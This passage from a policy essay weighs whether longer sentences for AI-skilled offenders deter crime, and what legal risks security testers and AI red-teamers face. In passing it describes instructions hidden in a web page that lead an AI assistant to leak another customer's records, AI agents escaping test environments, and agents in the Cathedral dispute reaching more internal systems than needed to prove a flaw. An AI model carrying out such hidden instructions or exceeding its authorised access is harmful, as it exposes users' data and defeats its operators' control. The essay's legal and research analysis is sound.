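These cases come from three legal systems and involve very different crimes, so we cannot tell from the sentences whether judges treat AI as an aggravating factor in practice. Federal sentencing statistics do not help much either, because the Commission counts how often judges apply each adjustment, and there is no adjustment for AI. If a judge gives a fraudster an extra year for cloning a voice, the judge may explain this at the hearing, but the sentence will appear in the tables like any other above the range.

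## Whether longer sentences deter skilled offenders

The Justice Department wanted its AI adjustment partly to "send a valuable early signal," and the Ninth Circuit suggested in Petersen's case that skilled criminals may call for a greater deterrent. Both ideas depend on people learning about a longer sentence and deciding against a crime because of it.

The two-level increase in section 3B1.3 can stop an engineer from committing a fraud only if she knows that using her skill can lengthen her sentence, thinks she might well get caught, and cares about the extra months on top of those she would face anyway. She must also not commit the same fraud in a way the rule doesn't cover.

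Longer sentences can deter only offenders who know about them, and skilled offenders may not. In 2008 the criminologist Michael Tonry noted a lack of research on whether would-be criminals know anything about sentencing laws, according to The Marshall Project's *Politicians Still Say Longer Prison Sentences Prevent Gun Violence* (2015). Most people could guess that using a gun lengthens a robbery sentence, but few would guess that the federal guidelines add two levels for a special skill. Even someone who had read section 3B1.3 could not be sure it covered her, since judges disagreed about whether Michael Lord's computer skills qualified.

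Tonry also observed that judges who must add years for a gun often shorten the sentence for the robbery itself. Federal judges can likewise offset the increase for special skill, as Reichert's judge did when he used a variance to remove the two added levels.

A weakness of any rule based on skill is that offenders can sometimes avoid the increase by committing the same crime with less skill. An engineer who had read the case law could use a public chatbot instead of fine-tuning her own model, which would probably spare her the increase without reducing the harm to her victims. The switch might still help if the chatbot's provider blocked her requests or kept records that led the police to her.

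### The expected sentence

Economists often measure the threat of punishment by the expected sentence, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its length. Durlauf and Nagin hold this product constant and ask which combination of probability and length a government should choose, given that police and prisons both cost money.

The numbers below are illustrative, but the increase from 24 to 30 months, or 25%, is about what two levels add in the middle of the sentencing table.

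| Chance of punishment | Sentence if punished | Expected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24 months | 0.48 months |
| 2% | 30 months | 0.60 months |
| 3% | 24 months | 0.72 months |
| 1% | 30 months | 0.30 months |

At a 2 percent chance of punishment, the six extra months raise the expected sentence by 0.12 months, or about four days. The police could add the same amount by raising the chance of punishment to 2.5 percent, and twice as much by raising it to 3 percent.

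The last row bears on Judge Posner's argument that crimes that are harder to detect need longer sentences. If an expert's skill halves her chance of punishment, her expected sentence is lower than an ordinary offender's even after the increase. Lengthening the sentence by a quarter offsets a drop in that chance from 2 to 1.6 percent at most.

Gary Becker's economic model of crime from the 1960s treats a small chance of a long sentence as equal to a larger chance of a short one. *Estimating the Deterrent Effect of Incarceration using Sentencing Enhancements* (Abrams, 2011) explains that the cheapest policy under this model is to detect few offenders and impose very large fines on them. But most offenders could not pay such fines. Later economists showed that more policing and shorter sentences may be the better choice if each extra year in prison feels less bad than the one before.

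### Certainty and severity

Research on actual offenders suggests that the two halves of the formula are not equal. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from a review of the evidence that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of what follows. He relies on five studies that he finds convincing:

- In a randomized trial, people who owed court-ordered fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent spell in jail, even a short one.
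- Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two convictions for serious felonies risked 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 percent lower than that of people whom prosecutors had also tried for a second such felony, but who were convicted of something less serious.
- In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony records so that they would get much longer sentences. Gun homicides did not fall noticeably compared with similar cities.
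- Two studies looked at young people turning 18, when adult penalties begin. One found almost no drop in offending. In the other, young men thought that their chance of going to jail for car theft had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

Nagin thinks the first months of a sentence deter much more than later ones. By that reasoning, the special-skill adjustment should deter most when sentences are short. It adds the most time in the most serious cases, but those sentences are already so long that the extra time probably deters hardly anyone.

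One likely reason certainty matters more is that people can lose their job and their family's respect from an arrest alone, however short the sentence. Tyler (2024), a review of how people perceive risk, also ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

Harsher penalties can deter people when they threaten something people value. In *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026) studied a large increase in speeding penalties in Queensland, Australia. Higher fines alone reduced reoffending only slightly. Higher fines combined with extra demerit points, which can cost drivers their licenses, reduced it by 4.6 percentage points. But the extra points also led more people to nominate somebody else as the driver. An engineer who can delete records or plant false ones has more ways to shift the blame than a motorist does.

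### What longer sentences for guns achieved

Sentence add-ons for guns, like the special-skill adjustment, lengthen a sentence because of how the offender committed the crime. They also help researchers separate deterrence from incapacitation, which is the prevention of crime by keeping offenders locked up. If a law adds three years to a robber's five-year sentence, the extra years have no incapacitating effect until the sixth year, because he would have been in prison until then anyway. So if robberies fall soon after a state passes the law, the threat of the extra years is probably the reason.

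Kessler and Levitt used this reasoning in *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*. In the year after California's Proposition 8 lengthened sentences for selected crimes, those crimes fell by more than 10 percent relative to similar crimes that the law did not cover.

Abrams applied the method nationwide. By 1996, thirty states had adopted a gun add-on or a similar law at different times, so he could compare states that had just passed one with states that had not. His data came from 521 police agencies covering about 40 percent of the population from 1965 to 2002. He found no significant change in the first year, but within three years gun robberies were about 5 percent lower. His other estimates of the decline were as high as 18 percent. Gun assaults did not change significantly, perhaps because people who commit assaults are less likely to weigh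 the consequences.

Robbers did not seem to switch to other crimes, since robberies without guns and burglaries also fell. Abrams takes this as a sign that some potential criminals gave up crime. These declines could also mean that something else was reducing crime in those states, especially as gun robberies seem to have started falling slightly before the laws took effect.

Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, is more skeptical. He reviewed the field for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded criminal justice reform. He obtained the data and code behind eight studies and found significant statistical problems in seven. Abrams had tested two kinds of gun law on two kinds of crime and found an effect in only one of the four combinations. Roodman's reanalysis cast doubt on that effect. He concluded that longer sentences deter crime mildly or not at all. Because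 his employer favored putting fewer people in prison, he also set out the best case against his own view, in which making sentences 10 percent longer cuts crime by about 1 percent.

If people with special skills responded at that rate, a two-level increase, which adds about 25 percent to prison time, would prevent roughly 2.5 percent of the crimes it covers. That estimate is optimistic, because robbers had probably heard of the gun laws, while skilled offenders may not have heard of this adjustment.

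### Police action against attacks for hire

The best evidence on deterring computer crime concerns "booters," websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. For $10 or $20 a month, a customer can flood someone's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Researchers can count many of these attacks because booters bounce traffic off badly configured machines, some of which are decoys that record it.

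Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, modeled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, adjusting for the seasons and the upward trend. They found five periods when attacks fell significantly below the expected number, and each followed a known event.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
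| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI makes three arrests and seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Two of the five events were sentencings, but the other four sentencings in booter or Mirai cases in this period were not followed by a significant drop. Attackers also did not respond more to harsher sentences. The operator of one booter got 24 months, later cut to 21, with no visible effect. The two sentences that were followed by drops were lighter. The one in the vDOS case was suspended, and the Mirai author got six months of home confinement and community service. If these two sentencings deterred anybody, they probably did so by showing that the police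 could identify people. It is uncertain whether they did, because Collier and colleagues looked for drops first and then matched them to events, so some of the matches may be coincidences.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the adverts cost a few thousand pounds, but that their effect disappeared soon after they ended.

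Vu and colleagues studied a larger police campaign. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the biggest booters, and British police set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent and recovered within about six weeks. Some of the drop may have been a normal Christmas lull. More than half of the seized services came back, typically within a day, with 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had almost no effect.

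Police are still seizing booters, but the trade has survived. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a service with more than 550,000 users that had already lost one web address in 2022. The same month, *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the number of attacks might be falling, partly because of the police, but that attackers were using larger networks of hijacked machines to make each attack more intense.

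These results mostly concern people without special skills. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, an account by Cambridge researchers, describes the typical customers as young and inexperienced. Many of them wrongly thought that booters were legal, so they could learn something from an advert that a security engineer would already know. Vu and colleagues thought it would be a success to turn these attacks from a mass crime into a problem of skilled individuals, which implies that they expect skilled attackers to continue.

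The people who run booters are a better comparison, since some of them are programmers. After the first seizures, 23 of the 48 services never returned. One operator wrote that the income was "risky and unsustainable" because more police action was coming. Another sought freelance work, listing six programming languages. Some skilled offenders can evidently be deterred, but these two were reacting to the police, and no government had lengthened sentences.

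### Whether experts are easier to deter

There are good reasons to expect experts to respond more to longer sentences than other offenders do. They are more likely to plan their crimes, and gun robbers, who plan theirs to get money, responded to longer sentences while people who committed assaults apparently did not. Experts may also know the law better. A highly paid machine-learning engineer loses more by going to prison than someone without a job.

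The last of these arguments doesn't really support longer sentences, though it is a better argument for catching more offending engineers. The engineer would lose most of what she stands to lose, including her job and reputation, on conviction or even on arrest, and two more offense levels would hardly change that.

There is also some evidence that having a career does not restrain computer criminals as it does other offenders. *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) compared 870 Dutch adults suspected of computer crimes with more than 1.1 million suspected of other crimes, following the same people from 2000 to 2012. People were less likely to commit ordinary crimes in years when they had a job or were studying, but there was no significant reduction for computer crimes. They were less likely to commit either kind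 in years when they lived with a partner. The researchers suggest that jobs and courses also give people the knowledge and access they need to commit computer crimes. The data cover only people who came to the attention of the police, so they may miss the most capable offenders.

Experts may also be harder to catch. In 2018 British prosecutors brought only 51 cases under the Computer Misuse Act, the main law against hacking, and won 45, according to The Register (2019). Of the people found guilty between 2008 and 2018, 16 percent went straight to prison. An offender who knows these figures may be harder to deter than one who does not.

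Many skilled offenders are also out of reach. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026), a paper on illegal markets, notes that many of the top cybercriminals live in places such as Russia, Nigeria and China, where politics or corruption may prevent cooperation with foreign police. Collier and colleagues found that the Webstresser takedown reduced attacks in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia. An American adjustment for special skill cannot deter an expert whom no American court will sentence, and it puts her American competitors at a slight disadvantage.

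### Reoffending by hackers

Punishment could also discourage the people who experience it from offending again. For crime in general, Nagin and his coauthors found that prison has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it, compared with punishments outside prison. Most of the studies Roodman reviewed also found more crime after longer sentences.

There is less evidence about hackers. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) followed 1,041 people whom British police had referred to a program that steers them away from computer crime. By September 2025, after periods ranging from a few months to almost eight years, only six (0.6 percent) had a later proven offense under the Computer Misuse Act. Another 138 had committed only other kinds of crime, bringing the total to 13.8 percent. National one-year reoffending rates are 25.8 percent for adults and 32.9 percent for juveniles.

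The agency makes no causal claim, and it had no control group. About four-fifths of the participants were under 18, so the results are weak evidence about trained professionals. The figure of six is also hard to interpret because so few computer crimes lead to a conviction. Still, it does not support the idea that only prison will stop young hackers.

Individual cases can suggest otherwise. Cameron Wagenius, a US soldier, stole call records of more than 100 million AT&T customers and tried to extort money from telecommunications companies. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison, according to *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (Krebs, 2026). Prosecutors said he had help from Kenneth Schuchman, who had pleaded guilty in 2019 to running a network of hacked devices. While awaiting sentencing, Wagenius used other prisoners' email accounts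 to get people outside to ask a commercial AI tool questions for him, including for working code to exploit flaws in Windows. He said he was looking for weaknesses to report to the prison authorities, and prosecutors knew of no evidence that he had used any.

Petersen, the hacker who committed more fraud while on bail, is a similar example from the 1990s. But such cases cannot show how common reoffending is, because the news covers offenders who return to crime and get caught, not those who quietly take a job.

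### Keeping the expert in prison

Even if a longer sentence deters nobody, it may prevent crime by keeping an offender away from potential victims. Roodman thinks this happens with theft. He estimates that when California reduced imprisonment for less serious offenders in 2011, each year of prison avoided led to about 6.7 more property crimes.

Skilled computer criminals may be good candidates for incapacitation if a few of them do most of the damage. The Dutch research institute NSCR reports that a small number of people commit most website defacements, in which hackers replace a site's pages with their own. Imprisoning one of them could prevent hundreds of attacks.

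Imprisoning an offender prevents less crime if someone else takes their place. Drug dealing is the classic example. The number of people in prison for drug crimes rose fifteenfold between 1980 and 2000, and Roodman cites an estimate that this raised the street price of cocaine by only 5 to 15 percent. Selling attacks is also a trade, and Vu and colleagues note that arresting one seller can help the others.

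Software makes an arrested expert easier to replace, because others can keep using the expert's code. In September 2016, for example, fear of arrest apparently led one of the Mirai malware's creators to publish its source code on a hacking forum, so that he would have an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks later, attackers used a network built with Mirai to disrupt Twitter, PayPal and Netflix.

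An engineer who fine-tunes a model for fraud could release it with one upload, and imprisoning her would not remove the copies. If AI agents can do the work for people with little skill, her replacement would not need her training. Incapacitation should work better when she keeps the model to herself and runs a service that others depend on. After the Webstresser takedown, a number of smaller booters also went offline, probably because they had been buying their attacks from it. But seizing a service would also cut off those who depend on it, so this example does not show that the operator needs extra months in prison.

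### How to measure the special-skill adjustment

No published study appears to have measured whether the special-skill adjustment deters anyone. The studies of sentence severity that Roodman reviewed examined subjects such as drunk driving, repeat felonies and guns, and none concerned skill. Official statistics do not help because the Sentencing Commission counts special skill together with abuse of trust.

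Abrams's method would not work directly, because section 3B1.3 applies in every federal court, leaving no states without it for comparison. But if the Commission amended the section to cover named AI skills, such as fine-tuning, researchers could compare crimes affected by the change with similar crimes that were not, as Kessler and Levitt did in California. They would have to count crimes using victims' reports or decoy systems rather than convictions, because prosecutors might look harder for skilled defendants after the change. They would also have to judge from the crime alone whether an expert had committed it, which AI is making harder.

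The likely effect is also too small to detect. If experts committed 1,000 such crimes a year and the adjustment prevented 2.5 percent of them, the yearly total would fall by 25, but chance alone would typically move it up or down by about 30.

A randomized experiment with warnings would be more practical. Police could rerun the British adverts in randomly chosen places or weeks, with some adverts stressing that offenders get caught and others stressing longer sentences for experts, and run none in the rest. This would compare how well the two messages deter, at least for crimes whose victims live near the offenders, as most booter victims seem to.

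Before running larger studies, researchers should ask a few thousand machine-learning engineers and security professionals what they think would happen to someone with their training who used it for fraud. They could then tell a random half about the sentencing adjustment and see whether this changed how risky the fraud seemed to them. The answers would not show how respondents would actually behave. But if almost none of them had heard of the adjustment, it could hardly be deterring them now, and the larger studies could wait until it was better known.

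## Risks for researchers, security testers and other legitimate experts

The special-skill adjustment neither deters crime nor discourages lawful work among engineers who have never heard of it. A new rule aimed at AI experts could discourage lawful work, because publicity meant to warn criminals would also reach everyone else in the field. Careful professionals and their employers' lawyers would probably study the rule more closely than fraudsters would.

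Some lawful work resembles crime. Security testers break into computer systems to find flaws before criminals do, often for a reward from the company, called a "bug bounty." AI researchers similarly "red-team" models by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Both kinds of work require skills that can increase an offender's sentence under section 3B1.3.

An increased sentence for technical AI expertise would apply only after a conviction, so experts who break no law would not receive one. This is enough to protect most AI engineers, because nobody would mistake stealing £1 million from a payment system for research. It offers less protection where the limits of a crime are unclear, because a security tester may not find out whether she broke the law until a jury decides.

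### Where the offense is unclear

The main US computer-crime statute punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the authorization they have, but it does not define "authorization." The Supreme Court narrowed the second offense in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because that part of the system was open to him whatever his motive. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a written policy can put part of a system off limits or only a technical barrier can.

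That footnote matters for AI testing. Suppose a researcher with an ordinary account breaks the terms of service by persuading a chatbot to give instructions it should refuse to give. She has probably committed no crime, because she has not entered anything that was closed to her, but a prosecutor could argue that the terms set the limits of her access. If she instead hides instructions in a web page, and a company's AI assistant reads the page and sends her another customer's records, the result is much the same as a break-in, even though she never used a stolen password.

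AI agents also create legal uncertainty for testers. A tester might tell an agent to examine her own company's software, and the agent might follow a connection into a supplier's system. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), lawmakers and legal experts are already debating whether to use the same statute against AI companies whose agents escape their test environments. If courts or Congress extended the law to cover those companies, it might well cover the tester too.

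Her training would not help her in any of these cases. The prosecutor could use her expertise to prove a guilty mind, and the judge could use it again to raise the sentence.

### What two levels add

In the simplest case, a first offender who broke into a system, copied nothing of value and caused no financial loss would face a sentencing range of zero to six months with or without the increase.

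But a tester can cause a large loss without stealing anything. For crimes under the computer-crime statute, the guidelines count the victim's reasonable costs of investigating the break-in and restoring its systems, even if the offender could not have foreseen them. If a company spent $800,000 on this after an intrusion by a tester, she would reach level 20, the same as the earlier example of a fraudster who took $800,000. (The maximum sentence for the particular charge could still keep her below the range.)

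Most federal defendants plead guilty, so the increase matters partly because it affects that decision. At this offense level, a defendant who pleads guilty normally gets a three-level reduction.

| | Range after trial | Range after a guilty plea |
|---|---|---|
| No special-skill adjustment | 33–41 months | 24–30 months |
| With the adjustment | 41–51 months | 30–37 months |

Without the adjustment, the middle of the sentencing range is 27 months after a guilty plea and 37 months after a trial conviction. A defendant who wants to spend as little time in prison as possible should therefore plead guilty if she thinks the chance of conviction at trial is above 73 percent (27 divided by 37). With the adjustment in both columns, the threshold is still 73 percent, because both sentences grow in about the same proportion.

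The pressure to plead guilty comes from bargaining. If the prosecutor offers not to seek the increase in return for a plea, the defendant faces 27 months if she pleads guilty and 46 if she is convicted at trial. The chance of conviction above which a plea gives her the shorter expected sentence falls to 59 percent. A tester who believed she had a one-in-three chance of acquittal would accept this offer, though she would go to trial without it. The judge does not have to accept an agreement about the adjustment, which makes the offer worth somewhat less. A real defendant would also worry about legal fees and a conviction that could end her career.

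The sentencing increase can pressure a person with a decent defense to plead guilty, but only where the loss is large and the prosecutor uses the increase as leverage in plea negotiations. This risk is real, but smaller than the risk from uncertainty about what the offense itself covers.

### Do researchers hold back?

Some survey evidence suggests that security researchers fear legal consequences. In 2016 a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published a survey of 414 security researchers. Sixty percent gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. In Britain, the CyberUp Campaign and the trade body techUK reported in 2020 that 80 percent of the cybersecurity professionals they surveyed worried about breaking the law when they researched vulnerabilities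 or investigated attackers.

Neither survey took a random sample, and CyberUp campaigns to change the law, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. Respondents' statements that legal action might deter them are also weaker evidence than a list of abandoned projects. Neither survey asked about sentencing, but the British result is still useful. England and Wales have no special-skill adjustment, yet British testers worry anyway, which suggests that most of the fear comes from the offense itself.

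For AI, the evidence is mostly about companies' rules. A review of seven leading generative AI developers found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Developers also suspended researchers who reported flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that the implicit threat of a ban discourages independent safety testing. About 350 researchers signed an open letter asking for basic protections and fairer access, according to one organizer's talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. The signatures show that many people in the field see a problem, but not how much research it has prevented.

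These researchers are much more likely to lose an account than to go to prison, and a change to the sentencing guidelines would not affect their risk of losing an account. A new AI rule could still make things worse for them, because a university lawyer who has to approve a red-teaming project may not realize that the rule applies only after conviction, or may realize it and still find it simpler to reject the project.

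### The American charging policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the computer-crime statute. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what she learns primarily to make that kind of device or service safer. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), payment does not disqualify a researcher, so a tester who collects a bounty can still be acting in good faith.

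The policy guides prosecutors but gives researchers no enforceable rights, so a defendant cannot get a case dismissed by showing that a prosecutor ignored it. The main check is within the department, where prosecutors must consult computer-crime specialists before charging anyone. To charge someone against the specialists' written advice, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General's office and sometimes get its approval. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy does not affect civil lawsuits. It also does not bind state prosecutors.

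The policy covers AI systems only in part. An AI assistant that leaks customers' records has a security flaw, but giving Black patients worse medical advice is a serious fault that is not a security flaw. HackerOne (2025), which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, told the White House's science office that the policy does not explicitly cover tests for toxic content and other non-security harms, which leaves researchers who run them at legal risk. The risk is probably small for those who only type questions into a public chatbot, since it is doubtful that this is unauthorized access.

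The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, under which a jury convicted Jeffrey Reichert of selling modified game consoles, has a similar gap. It also bans people from bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and there is one for security research. Researchers asked for another to cover research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. The Justice Department supported more protection for such work, according to HackerOne (2024), but the Office refused the request in October 2024, as reported in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

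The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* finds some good news in the refusal, because the Office doubted that common techniques such as prompting a model past its filters violate Section 1201 at all. The next round has begun, and on October 28, 2026, the Office said it intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Security research should therefore keep its exemption until 2030. The Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and will take comments on them until March 2027.

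### Britain and Portugal

Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorization, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. It has no public interest defense. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government intended to add a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*.

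Parliament did not appear to have enacted it by September 2026, when the official online copy of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* was still listed as last modified in February 2023. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the heads of two policing agencies called for more powers in the form of Cybercrime Risk Orders, citing the prosecution over the hacking of Transport for London, the capital's transit authority. If such orders restricted suspects before conviction, they could interfere with lawful technical work more directly than a longer sentence would.

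A Portuguese decree published on December 4, 2025, carried out an EU cybersecurity directive and revised the country's cybercrime law to protect people who help identify vulnerabilities in good faith, as HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* explains. The decree took effect on April 3, 2026, according to Cruz Santos's *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity* (2026).

Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research* lists several strict conditions for the exemption. Researchers may do only what is necessary to detect the flaw, without disrupting services or altering data. They may not use denial-of-service attacks, phishing, stolen passwords or malware. They must keep any data confidential and delete it within ten days after the flaw is fixed. To qualify, they must report their research to the national cybersecurity center even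 if the owner consented to it. A Portuguese tester who meets the conditions can rely on this exemption in court, but American testers have no equivalent.

The exemption would apply to a weakness in an AI system that lets outsiders reach data or take control. It does not seem to apply to research on bias or harmful advice, because it covers vulnerabilities. Many researchers studying those problems will not need it, because they have not broken into any system.

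### Promises from AI companies

Companies can offer a "safe harbor," a promise not to take legal action against people who test their products in good faith. Anthropic's bug bounty terms of May 2026 include one for testers who look for flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, avoid harm, and exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. Testers must not keep data or read messages on purpose, and they must report any data they reach by accident.

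The terms exclude "jailbreaks" (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems with what a model says. Researchers can email those to a different address. Anthropic has also run a bounty for jailbreaks that defeat its newest safeguards, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. OpenAI selects a network of outside testers through applications and commissions work from them, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. These arrangements protect the people the companies have invited better than they protect anyone else.

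In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a standard promise for AI research that companies can voluntarily adopt. It fills the main gap in the older promises by covering attempts to bypass safeguards and tests for unintended outputs. Companies that adopt it also agree to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work.

The weak point in any such promise is who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. Anthropic's terms leave this to the company's "sole determination." HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, instead advises companies not to judge good faith on their own, and not to withdraw protection afterward without clear evidence of bad faith. Even a generous promise binds only the company that made it. It would be useful evidence of authorization, but a prosecutor could still bring charges.

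| Protection | Binds | Computer intrusion | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US charging policy, 2022 | Federal prosecutors, internally | Yes, in good faith | Security flaws only |
| US copyright exemption | Courts | Yes, for security research | Trustworthiness research refused in 2024 |
| UK defense | Nobody yet | Planned | Unclear |
| Portuguese exemption | Courts | Yes, on strict conditions | Probably security flaws only |
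| Company safe harbors | The company | Usually | Only where the terms include it |

### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge good faith when AI agents do the testing. Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup focused on military uses, notified Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other firms' business software. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said Cathedral's researchers had earlier tried for several days to break into Anthropic's software directly and failed.

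Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. The data accessed included business contact details and some basic account records, but no source code, model weights or conversations with users. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its program that pays researchers for finding flaws by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

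In Cathedral's favor, it told the target, and the weakness was worth knowing about because other attackers could have used the same software. Its interest in publicity does not settle the matter, because nearly every security company has one.

The stronger points against it concern the amount of access. Under Anthropic's terms of May 2026, a tester should stop once she has shown that a flaw exists, and reaching several departments' systems appears to go further. The public accounts do not establish how much the agents opened and how much they only could have opened, and the operators may not have known either. An agent can quickly read far more files than a person would, and even an honest tester cannot give a complete report without complete logs.

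The flaws were also in other companies' products. Anthropic can promise not to sue over its own systems, but it cannot give permission on behalf of its suppliers.

The reports describe a dispute over the program's rules, with no criminal charges. If a similar case led to a conviction, the engineers who built the agents would be obvious candidates for the special-skill adjustment, while an amateur who rented an agent and used it on the same software probably would not.

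### A record that counts both ways

Legitimate experts leave more evidence of their skill than other people. A professional tester may have a degree, certifications, published code, conference talks and a public profile listing the flaws she has reported. If prosecutors charge her, she needs this record to show good faith. If the jury convicts her anyway, the same record makes it easy for the judge to find that she has a special skill.

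An amateur of equal ability who worked under a false name leaves much less evidence of skill than a credentialed expert. Prosecutors would have to prove his skill from the crime itself, and an AI agent may have done most of the work. The Third Circuit's ruling on Kyereme, the contractor with degrees and certificates, already shows how strongly credentials can support a finding of skill. The risk also varies among experts, since a tester at a large firm usually has a contract setting out what she may attack and a lawyer to check it, while a student or freelancer often has neither.

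The Ninth Circuit used Petersen's security advice to companies as evidence that his skill was legitimate, which helped justify a longer sentence. Marcus Hutchins's defensive work instead helped justify a shorter one.

In May 2017, the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped the spread of WannaCry, a ransomware attack that had disrupted British hospitals, by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. That August, FBI agents arrested him in Las Vegas for having helped, some years earlier, to create and sell Kronos, a program that steals banking passwords. The arrest alarmed other researchers, who often write and study malware for a living. The law professor Orin Kerr questioned whether making and selling malware was itself a crime under the statutes the prosecutors had used.

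The charges grew to ten. In April 2019 Hutchins pleaded guilty to two, each with a five-year maximum, and said he regretted his actions. His case shows how many charges a defendant may have to weigh but, given his admission, it does not show an innocent expert giving in to pressure. In July 2019 Judge J.P. Stadtmueller sentenced him to time served and a year of supervised release. The judge considered how young Hutchins had been and found "too many positives on the other side of the ledger." He also said that fixing the poor state of computer security would take people with Hutchins's skills.

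In 2018 a judge in Alaska sentenced three creators of the Mirai malware to probation and 2,500 hours of community service each, after they had helped the FBI with other investigations. Their expertise made them useful to the authorities in a way that an ordinary thief usually isn't.

The guidelines add two levels for using a special skill to commit a crime but give no fixed reduction for using it afterward to protect people, so a defendant has to persuade the judge to vary from the range. Judges who like the defendant will do so. Stadtmueller had an unusually easy case because the defendant had stopped a worldwide attack, which few offenders have done. An engineer who once sold a voice-cloning model to fraudsters and now quietly builds tools to detect cloned voices would have more trouble persuading a judge, although her work might prevent more harm than a longer sentence would.

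### Safeguards

If the Sentencing Commission extended section 3B1.3 to technical AI expertise, it could protect legitimate experts in several ways, including a good-faith exception. This would stop a judge from adding the two levels when the offender was doing real research and went too far. The Commission could borrow the Justice Department's definition, but it would have to remove the word "solely", because a researcher who also wants a bounty, a publication or a new customer could fail the test on a strict reading. The definition would also need to include AI research outside security. The exception would rarely apply, since prosecutors who follow the charging policy should not bring most of these cases. It would be most useful when the prosecutor disputed the defendant's good faith and the judge, after hearing the evidence, agreed with the defendant.

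The Commission could instead require that the skill made the crime possible, instead of only significantly facilitating it, as the present test requires. This would help the engineer who used a public chatbot for a fraud that anyone could have committed. It would also answer the complaint that judges punish credentials, because a degree would no longer be enough. But it would not help the convicted security tester, because her intrusion did require her skill, the same skill for which a client might have hired her.

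*Credit for disclosure* would reduce the sentence of an offender who reported the flaw, and what she had done, before anyone discovered it. The guidelines used to allow a departure for people who voluntarily revealed a crime that would probably have gone unnoticed, but judges now decide whether to grant any such reduction. A fixed reduction of two levels would cancel the skill increase and give a tester who has broken the law a reason to admit it. It would have to exclude anyone who demanded payment for keeping quiet, since extortionists also tell their victims about flaws. Deciding what counts as a full report when an agent did the work is a harder problem, as the Cathedral dispute suggests.

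| Safeguard | Tester convicted of unauthorized access | Engineer who used a public chatbot for fraud | Engineer who sold a fraud tool, then turned to defense |
|---|---|---|---|
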